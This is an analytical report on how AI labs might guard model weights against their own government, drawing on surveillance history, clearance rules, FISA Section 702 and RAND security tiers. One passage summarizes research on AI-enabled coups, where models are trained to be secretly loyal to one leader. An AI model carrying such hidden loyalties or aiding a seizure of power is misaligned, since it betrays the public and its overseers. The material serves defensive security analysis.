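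Amazon's growth is also a reason to doubt that speaking out was necessary. In December 2013 eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple, published an open letter calling for limits on government surveillance. Amazon, which had just won a $600 million cloud contract with the CIA, did not sign it and published no count of government data requests until 2015. Its early lead in cloud computing may have outweighed everything else, but its foreign customers don't seem to have punished it much for keeping quiet.

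In 2013 foreign customers feared that the US government would read their data, and since 2025 they have also feared that it could cut off their access to American technology. In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, who then lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. In January 2026 France announced that its civil servants would give up Zoom and Microsoft Teams for a French service by 2027. The June 2026 export restrictions on Anthropic's models gave foreign buyers of AI reason to fear losing access too.

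Microsoft responded to these fears in April 2025, when Smith promised that the company would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. He named no country, but it is hard to think of one besides the United States that could give Microsoft such an order. The Pentagon still included Microsoft in its agreements for classified networks in May 2026. This is better evidence for a lab than the 2013 cases, because the Pentagon made that decision under the same administration that punished Anthropic. But Microsoft promised to resist a hypothetical order and did not call the government an attacker.

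Such promises also have limits. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. A customer who heard that would probably care more about getting different legal arrangements than a more candid list of attackers.

To estimate roughly how much foreign business a lab would need to keep, suppose the lab in the earlier example earns $16 billion of its $40 billion annual revenue abroad.

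| If retaliation would cost the lab | Expected loss | Share of foreign revenue that naming must save |
|---|---|---|
| Direct government contracts only | $20 million | 0.1% |
| Those, and half of contractors' business | $320 million | 2% |
| The same, plus a year-long export order | $2.5 billion | 16% |

Naming its own government as a threat could plausibly save a lab 0.1 percent of its foreign revenue by reassuring a few nervous ministries and banks. Saving 2 percent would be difficult, because customers can get most of what they want by controlling their own encryption keys or using servers in their own country. Naming the government might also lose the lab some sales by alerting foreign buyers to a danger they had not considered.

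### How well the comparison fits an AI lab

Microsoft and Cisco were much harder to replace than an AI lab is today. The Pentagon could not have removed Windows from four million computers over a lawyer's remarks, but it moved most of its AI work off Claude within months. Google's AI lab is still somewhat protected because its parent also sells cloud services to the military, while Anthropic and OpenAI have much less protection.

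Most labs can better afford to lose the business, though, because they earn so little from defense. They may care more about what they could earn later. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion that the Defense Department earmarked in the last fiscal year for work by nine AI firms, including some that only own large stakes in suppliers. A lab that wants a large share of that money stands to lose more than its current defense revenue.

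The older companies also had reason to speak because their customers had read about the NSA in the newspapers and wanted to know what the companies would do about it, so silence looked like complicity. Nobody has published evidence that a US agency stole an AI lab's weights, so a lab that named its government now would have to explain why it had raised the subject. It could say that it was accusing nobody, which Google could not say in 2013, but an official might find an unprompted suspicion more insulting than a complaint about something the NSA had done.

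The evidence from 2013 helps a lab in one way, by showing that an American intelligence agency has secretly taken data from an American company that was already answering its legal demands. Officials therefore can't dismiss the fear as absurd, or argue that an agency with legal powers would never break in. A cleared lab would have to make this point without confirming leaked secrets, which may partly explain Drummond's "seems" and Chambers's "if".

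Microsoft, Google and Cisco were also defending their customers' privacy, which was a popular cause. A lab that worried about its weights would mainly be defending its own property. But US agencies want those weights to be secure, because China could also exploit a weakness that the NSA can use. The agencies had less reason to want Google's cables encrypted, since the NSA was collecting intelligence from them.

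The political setting is now much worse for a critic than it was in 2013, when the Obama administration was on the defensive. That administration appointed a panel to review surveillance, and the president met technology executives to hear their complaints. Congress ended the bulk collection of call records in 2015. The current administration has shown that it will use contracts and clearances against its critics. A lab would have some legal protection, which Microsoft and Google hardly needed in 2013.

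Eight companies signed the open letter in 2013, so an official who wanted to retaliate would have had to target most of the industry. AI labs could also act together, but the other leading labs gave Anthropic little public support in its case against the Pentagon and took over the work it lost. Until a leak or scandal gives them all the same reason to complain, a lab that names its government as an attacker will probably have to do it alone.

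## Can a cleared firm serve its government and guard against it?

A cleared firm can serve its government and still guard its model weights against secret copying, but its classified work makes part of that job harder. Companies keep classified work separate from everything else, and a lab can use similar separation to keep government users away from its most valuable files. But because classified work is kept separate, an employee who learned of a government plan to take the weights could tell almost nobody who could stop it. Separation also wouldn't protect the weights from a lawful order to hand them over.

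### How companies separate classified work

Under US rules, people may see classified information only if they hold a clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their work. The last condition, *need-to-know*, means that an engineer cleared for one program has no right to look at another. Companies keep classified files on networks with no link to their ordinary computers, and in locked rooms where staff may not bring phones. Some put all their classified work in a cleared subsidiary and formally bar the uncleared parent company from seeing it.

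Contractors with foreign owners need the most elaborate safeguards. In 2022, more than 600 facilities operated under some form of protection against foreign ownership, control or influence, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2022). The form depends mainly on how much control the owner has.

| Agreement | Owner's position | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Security control agreement | Minority stake, with a right to a board seat | A voice in the business |
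| Special security agreement | Majority stake or effective control | A voice in the business, but directors from outside outnumber the owner's |
| Proxy agreement | Majority stake or effective control | Legal title, while US citizens exercise the owner's rights |
| Voting trust | Majority stake or effective control | The financial benefit, while US trustees hold legal title |

Under a proxy agreement, the company must also be able to operate and finance itself independently of its owner, according to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*. Under a special security agreement, which is less drastic, the board sets up a permanent government security committee of cleared directors to oversee classified and export-controlled work. The facility security officer, the employee who runs the company's classified security, advises the committee, and the committee's chairman must agree to the officer's appointment,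 according to ISI Defense's *How FOCI Boards Work*.

BAE Systems, a British weapons maker, runs its American business under a special security agreement. Mike Turner, a former chief executive, once said that he and his British colleagues could see the American arm's financial results but little of its technology and few of its programs.

The outside directors serve both the company and the government. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* tells them to act in the company's best interests while remaining consistent with US national security concerns. They serve only with the government's approval, as DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, explained in a paper on how it would judge nominees. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025) warns that a company may struggle to remove a troublesome outside director, who might complain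 to the government about improper control.

### Could a lab turn the walls around?

All these agreements protect the government from the owner. An American lab without a controlling foreign owner would not sign one, but it could copy their design.

| Tool | What it does for the government | What a lab could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate subsidiary | Keeps the owner away from classified work | Keep government staff and inspectors away from research systems |
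| Isolated network | Keeps secrets off ordinary computers | Keep unreleased weights off any machine that a government user can reach |
| Need-to-know | Limits each secret to the people who use it | Limit the weights to a few engineers, whatever clearances others hold |
| Outside directors | Give officials people they trust on the board | Give directors with no government ties control over who can reach the weights |

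Most of this would work, because the tools restrict access regardless of who wants it. The last row is the most doubtful, because directors with no government ties would probably have no clearances, so nobody could show them classified evidence of a threat.

The larger difference is in enforcement. If a foreign owner breaks its agreement, DCSA can invalidate the company's clearance, and the owner may lose a large business. If an agency broke a promise to stay away from a lab's weights, the lab could end the contract or sue, but only if it found out. The government also knows how a company walls off its classified work, because it approves the plans and inspects the results. A lab would therefore do better to protect its weights with separate controls that DCSA has no reason to review.

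### How OpenAI and Anthropic arrange government work

OpenAI and Anthropic have described quite different arrangements with the Department of War. The table compares the February 2026 agreement described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) with Anthropic's work for the department before Anthropic and the department fell out.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Safety-trained models, none with "guardrails off" | Claude Gov, a set of dedicated models |
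| Location | Cloud only, not on drones or other devices | Partners' platforms, including classified networks |
| Lab's view of use | OpenAI runs and updates the safety software, with cleared staff "in the loop" | Anthropic has no direct view |
| Enforcement of limits | Contract, software and staff | Contract only |
| Intelligence work | The NSA and similar agencies would need a new agreement | Allowed foreign intelligence analysis and some collection |

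Claude Gov refuses less often than ordinary Claude when users give it classified material, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that software records a risk score for each Claude Gov prompt, but that the software can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models helped it in court. But a lab that can't see how the military uses its model probably can't see anyone copying it either, so it has to trust the cloud company and the government to guard the model. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude for government* still offered models in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret cloud regions, although the Pentagon was excluding the company from its own contracts. An agency that wanted those models' weights might find it easier to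 approach people who run the classified systems than to break into Anthropic.

OpenAI says its arrangement lets it check for itself that the Pentagon respects its limits. It can update the software that screens requests, and it says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. If the contract works as described, OpenAI has more protection than Anthropic had. It also keeps the kind of control over a deployed product that worried the D.C. Circuit in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon accepted that control anyway, so a lab can't easily predict how officials will react.

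OpenAI's cleared staff would be well placed to notice misuse, but they could not freely describe classified work to colleagues without clearances. Engineers could know that the government had broken the contract but be unable to explain how to the company's lawyers, unless some of the lawyers were cleared too. The contract language OpenAI has published covers surveillance, weapons and other uses of its models, but it doesn't mention copying the weights.

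### An engineer learns of a plan to copy the weights

Suppose a lab keeps an unreleased model in a two-terabyte file. Maya, an engineer with a security clearance, works for the lab at an intelligence agency's office. In a classified meeting, she hears that the agency, which has no court order, plans to copy the file with help from a contractor who maintains the lab's research servers.

| Whom Maya might tell | May she? |
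|---|---|
| The lab's security chief, who has no clearance | No |
| The cleared facility security officer | Only if the officer has access to that program and needs to know |
| A lawyer for the lab | Only on the same conditions |
| The FBI | Probably, through a secure channel, if she suspects a crime |
| The agency's inspector general | Yes, through a secure channel |
| The intelligence committees in Congress | Yes, but she must first tell the inspector general and follow instructions for contacting them securely |
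| A reporter | No |

Maya has signed a nondisclosure agreement that binds her for life unless the government releases her. If she breaks it, she could lose her clearance and probably her job, and prosecutors could charge her with a crime. A presidential order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, but she can't decide for herself that the plan is unclassified.

Maya can't safely drop a hint either. If she tells the security chief to watch the server contractor this month, she gives away the substance of the plan. The facility security officer might have a high enough clearance for the program but not be on its access list. Maya could tell the officer that she has a concern she can't describe, which would at least help her reach the right inspector general.

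The official channel is slow. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint is credible, and the agency head then has seven more to send it to Congress. Like a company's report to the FBI, such a complaint is more useful against a few officials acting without permission than against a plan that senior officials have approved.

The security chief therefore has to work without Maya's information. Something similar seems to have happened at Yahoo. Reuters reported in 2016 that the company had secretly written software to search its customers' incoming email on behalf of a US intelligence agency. Its chief executive and top lawyer had given the job to the email engineers and left out the security team. Within weeks the team found the software and thought hackers had broken in. The security chief, Alex Stamos, resigned when he learned that the chief executive had approved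 it. Yahoo called the report misleading and said no such scanning existed on its systems.

### Which defenses still work?

The security chief's best chance is a set of controls that were already in place before Maya went to the meeting.

Under multi-person approval, the system releases the weights only after a second engineer agrees. Suppose 20 engineers can give approval and the agency has recruited two of them. If the first recruit can choose who approves the request, they can choose the second, and the control fails. If the computer picks at random from the other 19, the request reaches the second recruit only about 5 percent of the time. Otherwise an honest colleague sees it and may ask why the first recruit wants a copy. The engineers should also be unable to change the approval system, or a recruit could switch it off.

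A lab can install hardware that limits how fast data leaves the systems holding its weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun doing this. The table shows how long the two-terabyte file would take to leave at three speeds, both at full size and if the thief first compressed it to a quarter of its size and accepted a cruder model.

| Outgoing speed | Full file | Compressed file |
|---|---|---|
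| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

At the slowest speed, the lab would have weeks to notice. But the contractor in Maya's story works on the servers and might walk out with a drive instead. To stop him, the lab would have to encrypt its drives, store the keys somewhere he can't reach, and search people as they leave.

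An access log can show that a maintenance account opened a file it had no reason to touch. The log helps only if someone reads it in time and no single administrator can alter it. It probably won't show which government was behind the access. The security chief could close the account and investigate the contractor without finding out what Maya knew.

These controls would not stop a valid order, because the second engineer would approve the copy and the log would record it as authorized. They might still stop the agency from taking more than the order allowed.

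### Divided duties and missing warnings

A cleared chief executive could learn about the plan in a classified briefing and be unable to tell the uncleared directors, who are supposed to supervise the company. If the executive objected too strongly, the agency might stop sharing other information the lab wanted. An outside director under a special security agreement would be in a similar position, with a duty to the company and a duty to avoid harming national security.

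Clearances also give the government influence over individual employees. An engineer who needs a clearance to keep a job may find it hard to refuse an official's request. A lab could reduce this risk by giving control of its weights only to people who do no government work, but then nobody with a clearance could warn them about anything classified, including a Chinese operation. The lab could instead share control between cleared staff and people who do no government work, so that every release needed approval from both groups.

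US intelligence agencies know more than most labs about skilled foreign hackers, and may share the best information only with people who have security clearances. They have strong reasons to warn a lab about Chinese spies, but no reason to warn it about their own operations. A lab can buy information from private security companies, but the American ones rarely write about American hackers. The lab is therefore likely to know much more about foreign threats than about the one Maya discovered.

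### Orders that a company may not discuss

The FBI can demand customer records with a *national security letter*, which doesn't need a judge's approval. The letter covers only basic account and billing records, not chatbot conversations or model weights. The FBI can also forbid the company to reveal the letter. The company may still tell its lawyers and any employees whose help it needs to comply, and it may ask a court to lift the ban.

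Companies can publish how many of these letters and secret surveillance orders they receive, but only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. When a company receives its first order under the surveillance act for a new product, it must generally wait 540 days before counting that order, and an AI lab could release several generations of models in that time.

A company can fight a secret order, but its customers may not hear about it for years. In 2008 Yahoo contested an order under an earlier surveillance law and lost. The government had threatened to ask for a fine of $250,000 a day. The public did not learn for about five years that Yahoo was the company involved.

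### Could Section 702 reach an AI lab?

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government order American companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The surveillance court approves the general rules for up to a year at a time, and officials then choose the targets without asking a judge about each one. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a government estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

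FISA Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection did not stop. The court had approved a new year of surveillance in March, and existing orders stay in force until they expire. Companies that comply are still protected from lawsuits, and the court can still hold those that refuse in contempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, if Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

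In mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to renew Section 702 through the annual defense bill. Senator Mark Warner thought a renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill, while Senator Dick Durbin doubted it could pass that year at all, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial drop in collection. He still wanted a quick renewal because he worried internet companies might refuse to comply.

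The law applies to a lab only if the lab counts as an "electronic communication service provider". The definition includes telephone companies, services that let users send or receive electronic communications, and companies that store or process data for the public. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that Congress later added any other service provider with access to equipment used to transmit or store communications, but exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants.

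Section 702 probably covered a lab that runs a public chatbot even before that change. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and answers are communications under the Stored Communications Act, a law used in ordinary criminal investigations, and that AI companies are providers under it. A government agent relied on the act in a warrant application for a user's data at OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may just have copied standard wording. She doesn't discuss Section 702, which uses the same legal definitions for these services, but a lab would have a hard time arguing that its chatbot falls under the act and not Section 702.

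The 2024 change matters more for the companies that house a lab's computers. According to the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties and policy institute, Congress changed the definition after a provider, reported to be a cloud data center, persuaded the surveillance court that the old one didn't cover it. The government didn't want to reveal what kind of company had won, so it wrote the new definition broadly enough to hide that. Goitein (2026), who works at the center, told senators that the law now covered "a dizzying range" of companies and organizations. Restore the Fourth, a campaign group, reports in *Scope of FISA Sec. 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified* that the government has since narrowed the provision, but outsiders can't check how far.

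If Section 702 covers a lab, the government could secretly obtain a foreign user's conversations with its chatbot. The collection must fall into approved categories, such as terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and drugs, according to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. A model's weights are not a foreign user's communications, so the law doesn't seem to let the government demand them. But for a lab's foreign customers, secret collection of their conversations may be a much more realistic danger than stolen weights, and the lab could tell them very little about the orders it received.

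### Are the walls enough?

Compartmentalization provides much of what a security chief wants. The controls on the weights apply no matter who the thief works for, so Maya's agency would face the same second approver and slow connection as a Chinese spy. The lab can build these controls without asking the Pentagon and keep its contract while they run. On this view, the lab doesn't need to accuse anyone, because it has already made the theft difficult.

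A skeptic would say that no one should rely on safeguards against the government that the government helped to create. The government decides who gets a clearance, approves the outside directors of foreign-owned contractors and inspects classified systems. It can forbid employees to report what they see and revoke the clearance of anyone who does. An agency that wanted the weights would already know a good deal about the lab's government unit and could probably find someone there to pressure.

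The skeptic is right about the security controls around classified work, which belong to the government as much as to the company. The criticism applies less to controls that the lab designs itself to protect model weights and runs on systems with no government users. Those controls could stop many secret attempts to copy an unreleased model, but they would not protect a copy already on a classified network or stop a lawful order.

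This makes compartmentalization poor evidence that a defense supplier can name its government as a threat. A lab can build all of these defenses without mentioning the United States in its security framework. The agreements with foreign-owned contractors do show that two sides can do business for years while one formally treats the other as a danger. But in those agreements the customer names the owner as the danger, and the owner accepts this because the customer can refuse to give it work. A lab with little government revenue can afford to lose the government as a customer, but it can't make the government accept being called a threat.

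## Can a lab defend against its own government without naming it?

A lab can guard against secret theft by its own government without naming it, because most controls that stop a foreign spy also stop a domestic one. Security specialists rank attackers by skill and resources, without naming countries. But a government needs little skill to search a building on its own territory, forbid employees to talk or halt exports. A lab has to add those methods to its list of threats separately, and the more precisely it describes them, the more easily officials will recognize their own government.

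### RAND's five tiers

RAND (2024) sorts attacks into five *operational capacity* tiers, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them. Each tier has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that a lab would need to defend against it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tiers to the theft of research know-how.

| Tier | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
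|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, plus state resources | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
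| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, plus state resources | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

The defenses become much more demanding at higher security levels. At SL3, a lab lets few people near the weights and has two independent layers of security. At SL4, it has four layers, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. SL5 calls for eight layers, a completely isolated network and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. Even then, RAND claims only that such a system could "plausibly" stop most OC5 operations. Some of the experts it consulted thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 attacker.

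### Does RAND treat the United States as an attacker?

The United States clearly belongs in OC5 on capability, although the definition names no country. To show how much states invest in hacking, RAND cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Its examples of real attacks include a back door that the NSA allegedly planted in a random-number generator used for encryption, and the CIA's secret purchase, with German intelligence, of a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which let the two agencies read other countries' messages. In another, US border officers detained a NASA employee returning from Chile and pressured him into letting them search his work phone. That case is the closest to what an American lab might fear, because the officers were on home soil and didn't need to hack anything.

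Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes that a foreign country is trying to steal the weights in secret. But RAND also warns that labs will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating on their own soil. RAND gives this warning in one sentence and doesn't say which countries it means.

RAND's estimates assume a foreign attacker. When its experts scored how feasible each method of attack was, they considered whether the attacker would accept the costs and risks. RAND expects a military takeover of a data center to be enormously costly and to provoke retaliation. That is true for a foreign army, but a government that sends soldiers into a building in its own capital doesn't risk a war. RAND itself cites a domestic case. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent soldiers into data centers across the country and held employees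 who resisted at gunpoint. A lab that relies on scores meant for foreign attackers will probably underestimate what its own government could do.

### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5, the highest security level, achievable. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the group's leaders, described the aim as giving US labs the option of SL5 within three years. The host institute, the Institute for Security and Technology, refers to "nation-state adversaries" on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* without naming any.

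*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the group's standard, was published in March 2026. It describes the main attackers as "the world's most cyber-capable institutions" and repeats RAND's figures of 1,000 people and $1 billion. Its goals are broader than RAND's, since they include protecting research secrets and preventing tampering and sabotage. Its threat model covers insiders, compromised suppliers, physical intrusion, network attacks, leaked signals such as a chip's power use, and inputs designed to mislead an AI model, but it does not include court orders or export bans.

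The draft's acknowledgments include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Rob Joyce, the NSA's former cybersecurity director, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The NSA fits the description of the attackers as well as any agency does. People from the labs and the agency evidently helped anyway, which is good evidence that neutral wording avoids offense.

The proposed defenses are less neutral than the threat model. Thiergart and colleagues design a private substitute for government clearances and have the lab's own security chief approve its secure rooms. But they leave open whether a lab can vet its staff well enough without classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only the government has the powers and capabilities that SL5 requires. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national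 program to secure "America's strategic AI assets".

If they are right, a lab would need help from one of the attackers on its list. Government vetting would make it harder for China to plant a spy, but it would also give US agencies a file on everyone with access to the weights. The draft standard also keeps each protected copy of the weights and the systems that use it in a single building, which would make the copy very hard to steal but easy for officials with a warrant to find.

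### Neutral wording that companies already use

Since 2012, Google has warned users about suspected state-backed attacks on their accounts. The warnings don't identify the state, so a user can't tell whether the attacker works for Beijing or Washington. Google can therefore protect the user without accusing anyone or revealing how it noticed the attack.

A government may object to a warning that doesn't name it if readers can infer which government is meant, as Apple found in India. Apple began warning iPhone users about "state-sponsored attackers" in 2021. In October 2023 several Indian opposition politicians received the warning and blamed their own government. Apple said it was not attributing the attacks to any particular state, but Indian officials pressed it to soften the message. By April 2024 Apple was warning of "mercenary spyware attacks" instead, and Reuters reported, citing one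 source, that the change followed Indian pressure.

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord of April 2018 is a better precedent for a defense supplier. Its 34 original signatories included Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and Dell, all of which sold to the Pentagon. They promised not to help governments launch cyberattacks against "innocent citizens and enterprises from anywhere." That includes the US government, and nothing suggests that any of them lost a contract for signing. Microsoft won the JEDI cloud contract the following year. But officials could easily accept the promise, because the Pentagon would not describe its targets as innocent. The companies also promised to restrain themselves, which is less provocative than announcing a defense against a customer.

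### What capability tiers miss

An attacker in one of RAND's higher tiers can do everything that one in a lower tier can, but legal authority doesn't follow that order. A local judge can sign a search warrant that China's best hackers could never obtain, and an investigator may need little money, staff or time to carry it out. The search would rank near the bottom by those measures, yet no security level would stop it, since a law-abiding lab would comply with the warrant.

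RAND includes "legal cover" among the resources of OC4 and OC5 attackers. For a foreign spy, this presumably means his own country won't prosecute him. For a domestic agent, it can mean the lab's guards have to step aside.

Home governments also have an advantage in obtaining know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can pass on a valuable research idea in a short conversation, and the experts at their workshop considered human spying the most serious threat. A domestic agency can invite an engineer for an interview, visit former employees at home and appeal to their patriotism. A hardware limit on outgoing data prevents none of this. The lab can only divide its research so that few people know how all the parts fit together, which slows the work.

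### Adding a home government's methods to a neutral list

Suppose a lab has its main site in one country and smaller offices in two others. Its threat list, taken from RAND, covers hacking, bribed employees, compromised suppliers and break-ins by attackers up to OC5. It protects its weights with an isolated network, slow outgoing connections, two-person approval and guards. The lab then adds five attack methods to the list and attributes each to "any country where we operate".

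| Added method | How the existing defenses fare | What the lab changes |
|---|---|---|
| A legal order, genuine or forged | Two employees approve the copy because it looks authorized | A legal team confirms each order with the court or agency that issued it, and releases only what it covers |
| Officials who enter openly and take equipment | The guards let them in | The lab encrypts its drives, keeps the keys elsewhere and has a lawyer record what leaves |
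| An order that forbids staff to speak | An employee who sees the copying can't report it | Automatic alerts go to several people, and staff know in advance which lawyer handles such orders |
| Limits on exports, chips or electricity | They are irrelevant, because nobody is stealing anything | The lab arranges backup power and several suppliers, and learns to switch off some customers without the rest |
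| An employee with secret duties to an agency | Background checks may favor a person with a government clearance | Every release of weights needs approval from people with different outside ties |

The changes in the first row are worth making even if the lab trusts its government completely. In 2021 hackers posing as police officers sent forged emergency requests to Apple and Meta, and both companies handed over customer data. A lab can truthfully say that it checks legal orders because criminals fake them.

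A lab can make its weights harder for any one government to seize by splitting the encryption key among employees in different countries. Suppose five employees each hold part of the key, and any three of them together can unlock the weights. If all five work at the main site, agents who raid it can find enough people to unlock them. If two work there, two in another country and one in a third, agents in any one country can reach at most two, so they can't unlock the weights without help from abroad.

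A court could still order the lab to produce the weights, and the lab would have to tell its foreign staff to cooperate. Export rules might also prevent the lab from giving foreign staff part of the key. If the lab destroyed keys to obstruct a search, its executives could go to prison. So this arrangement works against officials who act without an order and might give the lab time to contest one, but it can't defeat an order that the courts uphold.

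The lab can't prevent export limits or power cuts either, but it can reduce the damage. In June 2026, Anthropic switched a model off for everyone. A lab that could reliably tell permitted customers from forbidden ones might not have to do that, depending on how officials wrote the order.

Some security planners already add assumptions in this way. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished online tool of uncertain authorship, has optional settings labeled "AI as Insider Threat" and "Distrust Construction Firms". A setting for distrusting local authorities would fit the same format.

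Officials would probably still guess whom the lab had in mind. The phrase "any country where we operate" is most convincing when a lab has offices abroad, since it then has good reason to worry about orders from several governments. If all its staff and computers are in the United States, the phrase obviously means the US government. But an angry official still could not quote a sentence comparing his agency to foreign spies.

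### A confidential annex

A lab could publish the neutral list and name its government in an annex that only the board and outside auditors see, much like the redacted passages in Anthropic's Risk Reports. An auditor who knew that the list included the home government could test the relevant controls and report publicly whether they worked, without naming the government.

The annex might not stay secret. Investigators could subpoena it, a director could leak it, or shareholders could obtain it in a lawsuit and compare it with a vaguer warning in the lab's prospectus. Officials might be angrier than if the lab had published the statement, because the lab would seem to have been hiding its opinion of them. Some of the annex's intended readers also have ties to the government. In 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, to its board. A security chief might hesitate to show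 him such an annex, even though few people could judge it better.

### Letting an outside institute write it

An outside institute can discuss the home government without putting a lab's contracts at risk. RAND does a great deal of research for US defense and security agencies, but it paid for the 2024 report with gifts from supporters, which may have made the warning about home-soil operations easier to publish. A lab can adopt RAND's framework, including the warning, without writing anything about its own government.

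But these institutes rarely go further than the labs do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists "highly motivated and capable nation-state actors" and sophisticated insiders among the threats, which is as neutral as anything the labs publish. NIST, the US standards agency, has also drafted an *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats to AI data centers and gaps in their security. According to a law firm's note, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft carries out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Officials could hardly object if a lab copied its threat list from a federal agency, but such a list is unlikely to include federal agencies as a threat.

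A warning from an outside group also doesn't commit the lab to anything. If RAND writes that a home government might take the weights, customers still don't know whether a particular lab has prepared for that.

### Naming unlawful conduct instead of a state

A lab could name a kind of behavior as the threat instead of a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe one such behavior in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research group Forethought. They worry that a few people could use very advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse to take part in a coup, but AI systems that replaced them might be loyal to one leader. Someone could also train a model to be secretly loyal to him, or keep the most powerful systems for himself.

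Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials in its summary as the people most likely to stage such a coup. A supplier could adopt this list more easily than a list of hostile countries because it includes the lab's own chief executive as well as the president. A security framework might read: "Our controls must stop anyone, including our executives and public officials, from unlawfully copying our weights or using our models to seize power." An official who objected would have to justify an exception for unlawful acts.

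Davidson and colleagues also recommend defenses that RAND's security levels don't provide. They want labs to check models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. If an official persuaded a few engineers to make a model obey him, controls against theft would miss it because no weights would leave the lab. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights. A lab could still share its systems under such tight security by letting many people use a model while allowing very few to copy it.

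The weakness of this approach is that "unlawfully" covers a rogue agent but not an export order, a valid warrant or the Defense Production Act. Officials may also decide in secret that something is lawful, as Justice Department lawyers did with warrantless surveillance after the September 11 attacks. The people who carried out the surveillance could then say they were obeying the law. A lab that worries, as Anthropic did, about uses the law might allow would have to describe the conduct it wants to prevent, such as copying weights without a court order, whether or not that conduct is illegal.

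### Can outsiders check a defense nobody admits to?

A critic would say that a lab can't be held accountable for defending against its own government if it never promised to. If its framework mentions only "the most capable states", executives can tell worried employees that this includes the United States and tell the Pentagon that it doesn't. The wording also affects which security tests the lab pays for. If it hires testers only to imitate Chinese hackers, it will learn whether its network is safe from them, but neither the lab nor its customers will learn whether the night staff would hand the model weights to a federal agent.

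The usual reply is that a lab's defenses matter more than whether it names its government as a threat. Naming the NSA does not protect a lab that leaves its servers open. Security staff may also work better if they don't have to defend a political statement each time they ask for funding.

That reply is convincing for hacking and covert theft, but much weaker for court orders, searches and secrecy rules. A lab that thinks only about skilled foreign attackers may never build the defenses in the worked example, so the wording of its list affects what it protects. The critic is right that the lab should publish something more specific than a capability tier, but the lab can publish the methods without naming the government.

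Outsiders could then ask questions that have definite answers, such as who can approve a copy of the weights, whether the lab confirms a legal order before complying, and whether agents in one country could obtain enough keys to open the file. The lab could also hire testers to bring a demand from an invented agency to a data center, then publish whether the staff called a lawyer or handed over the drives.
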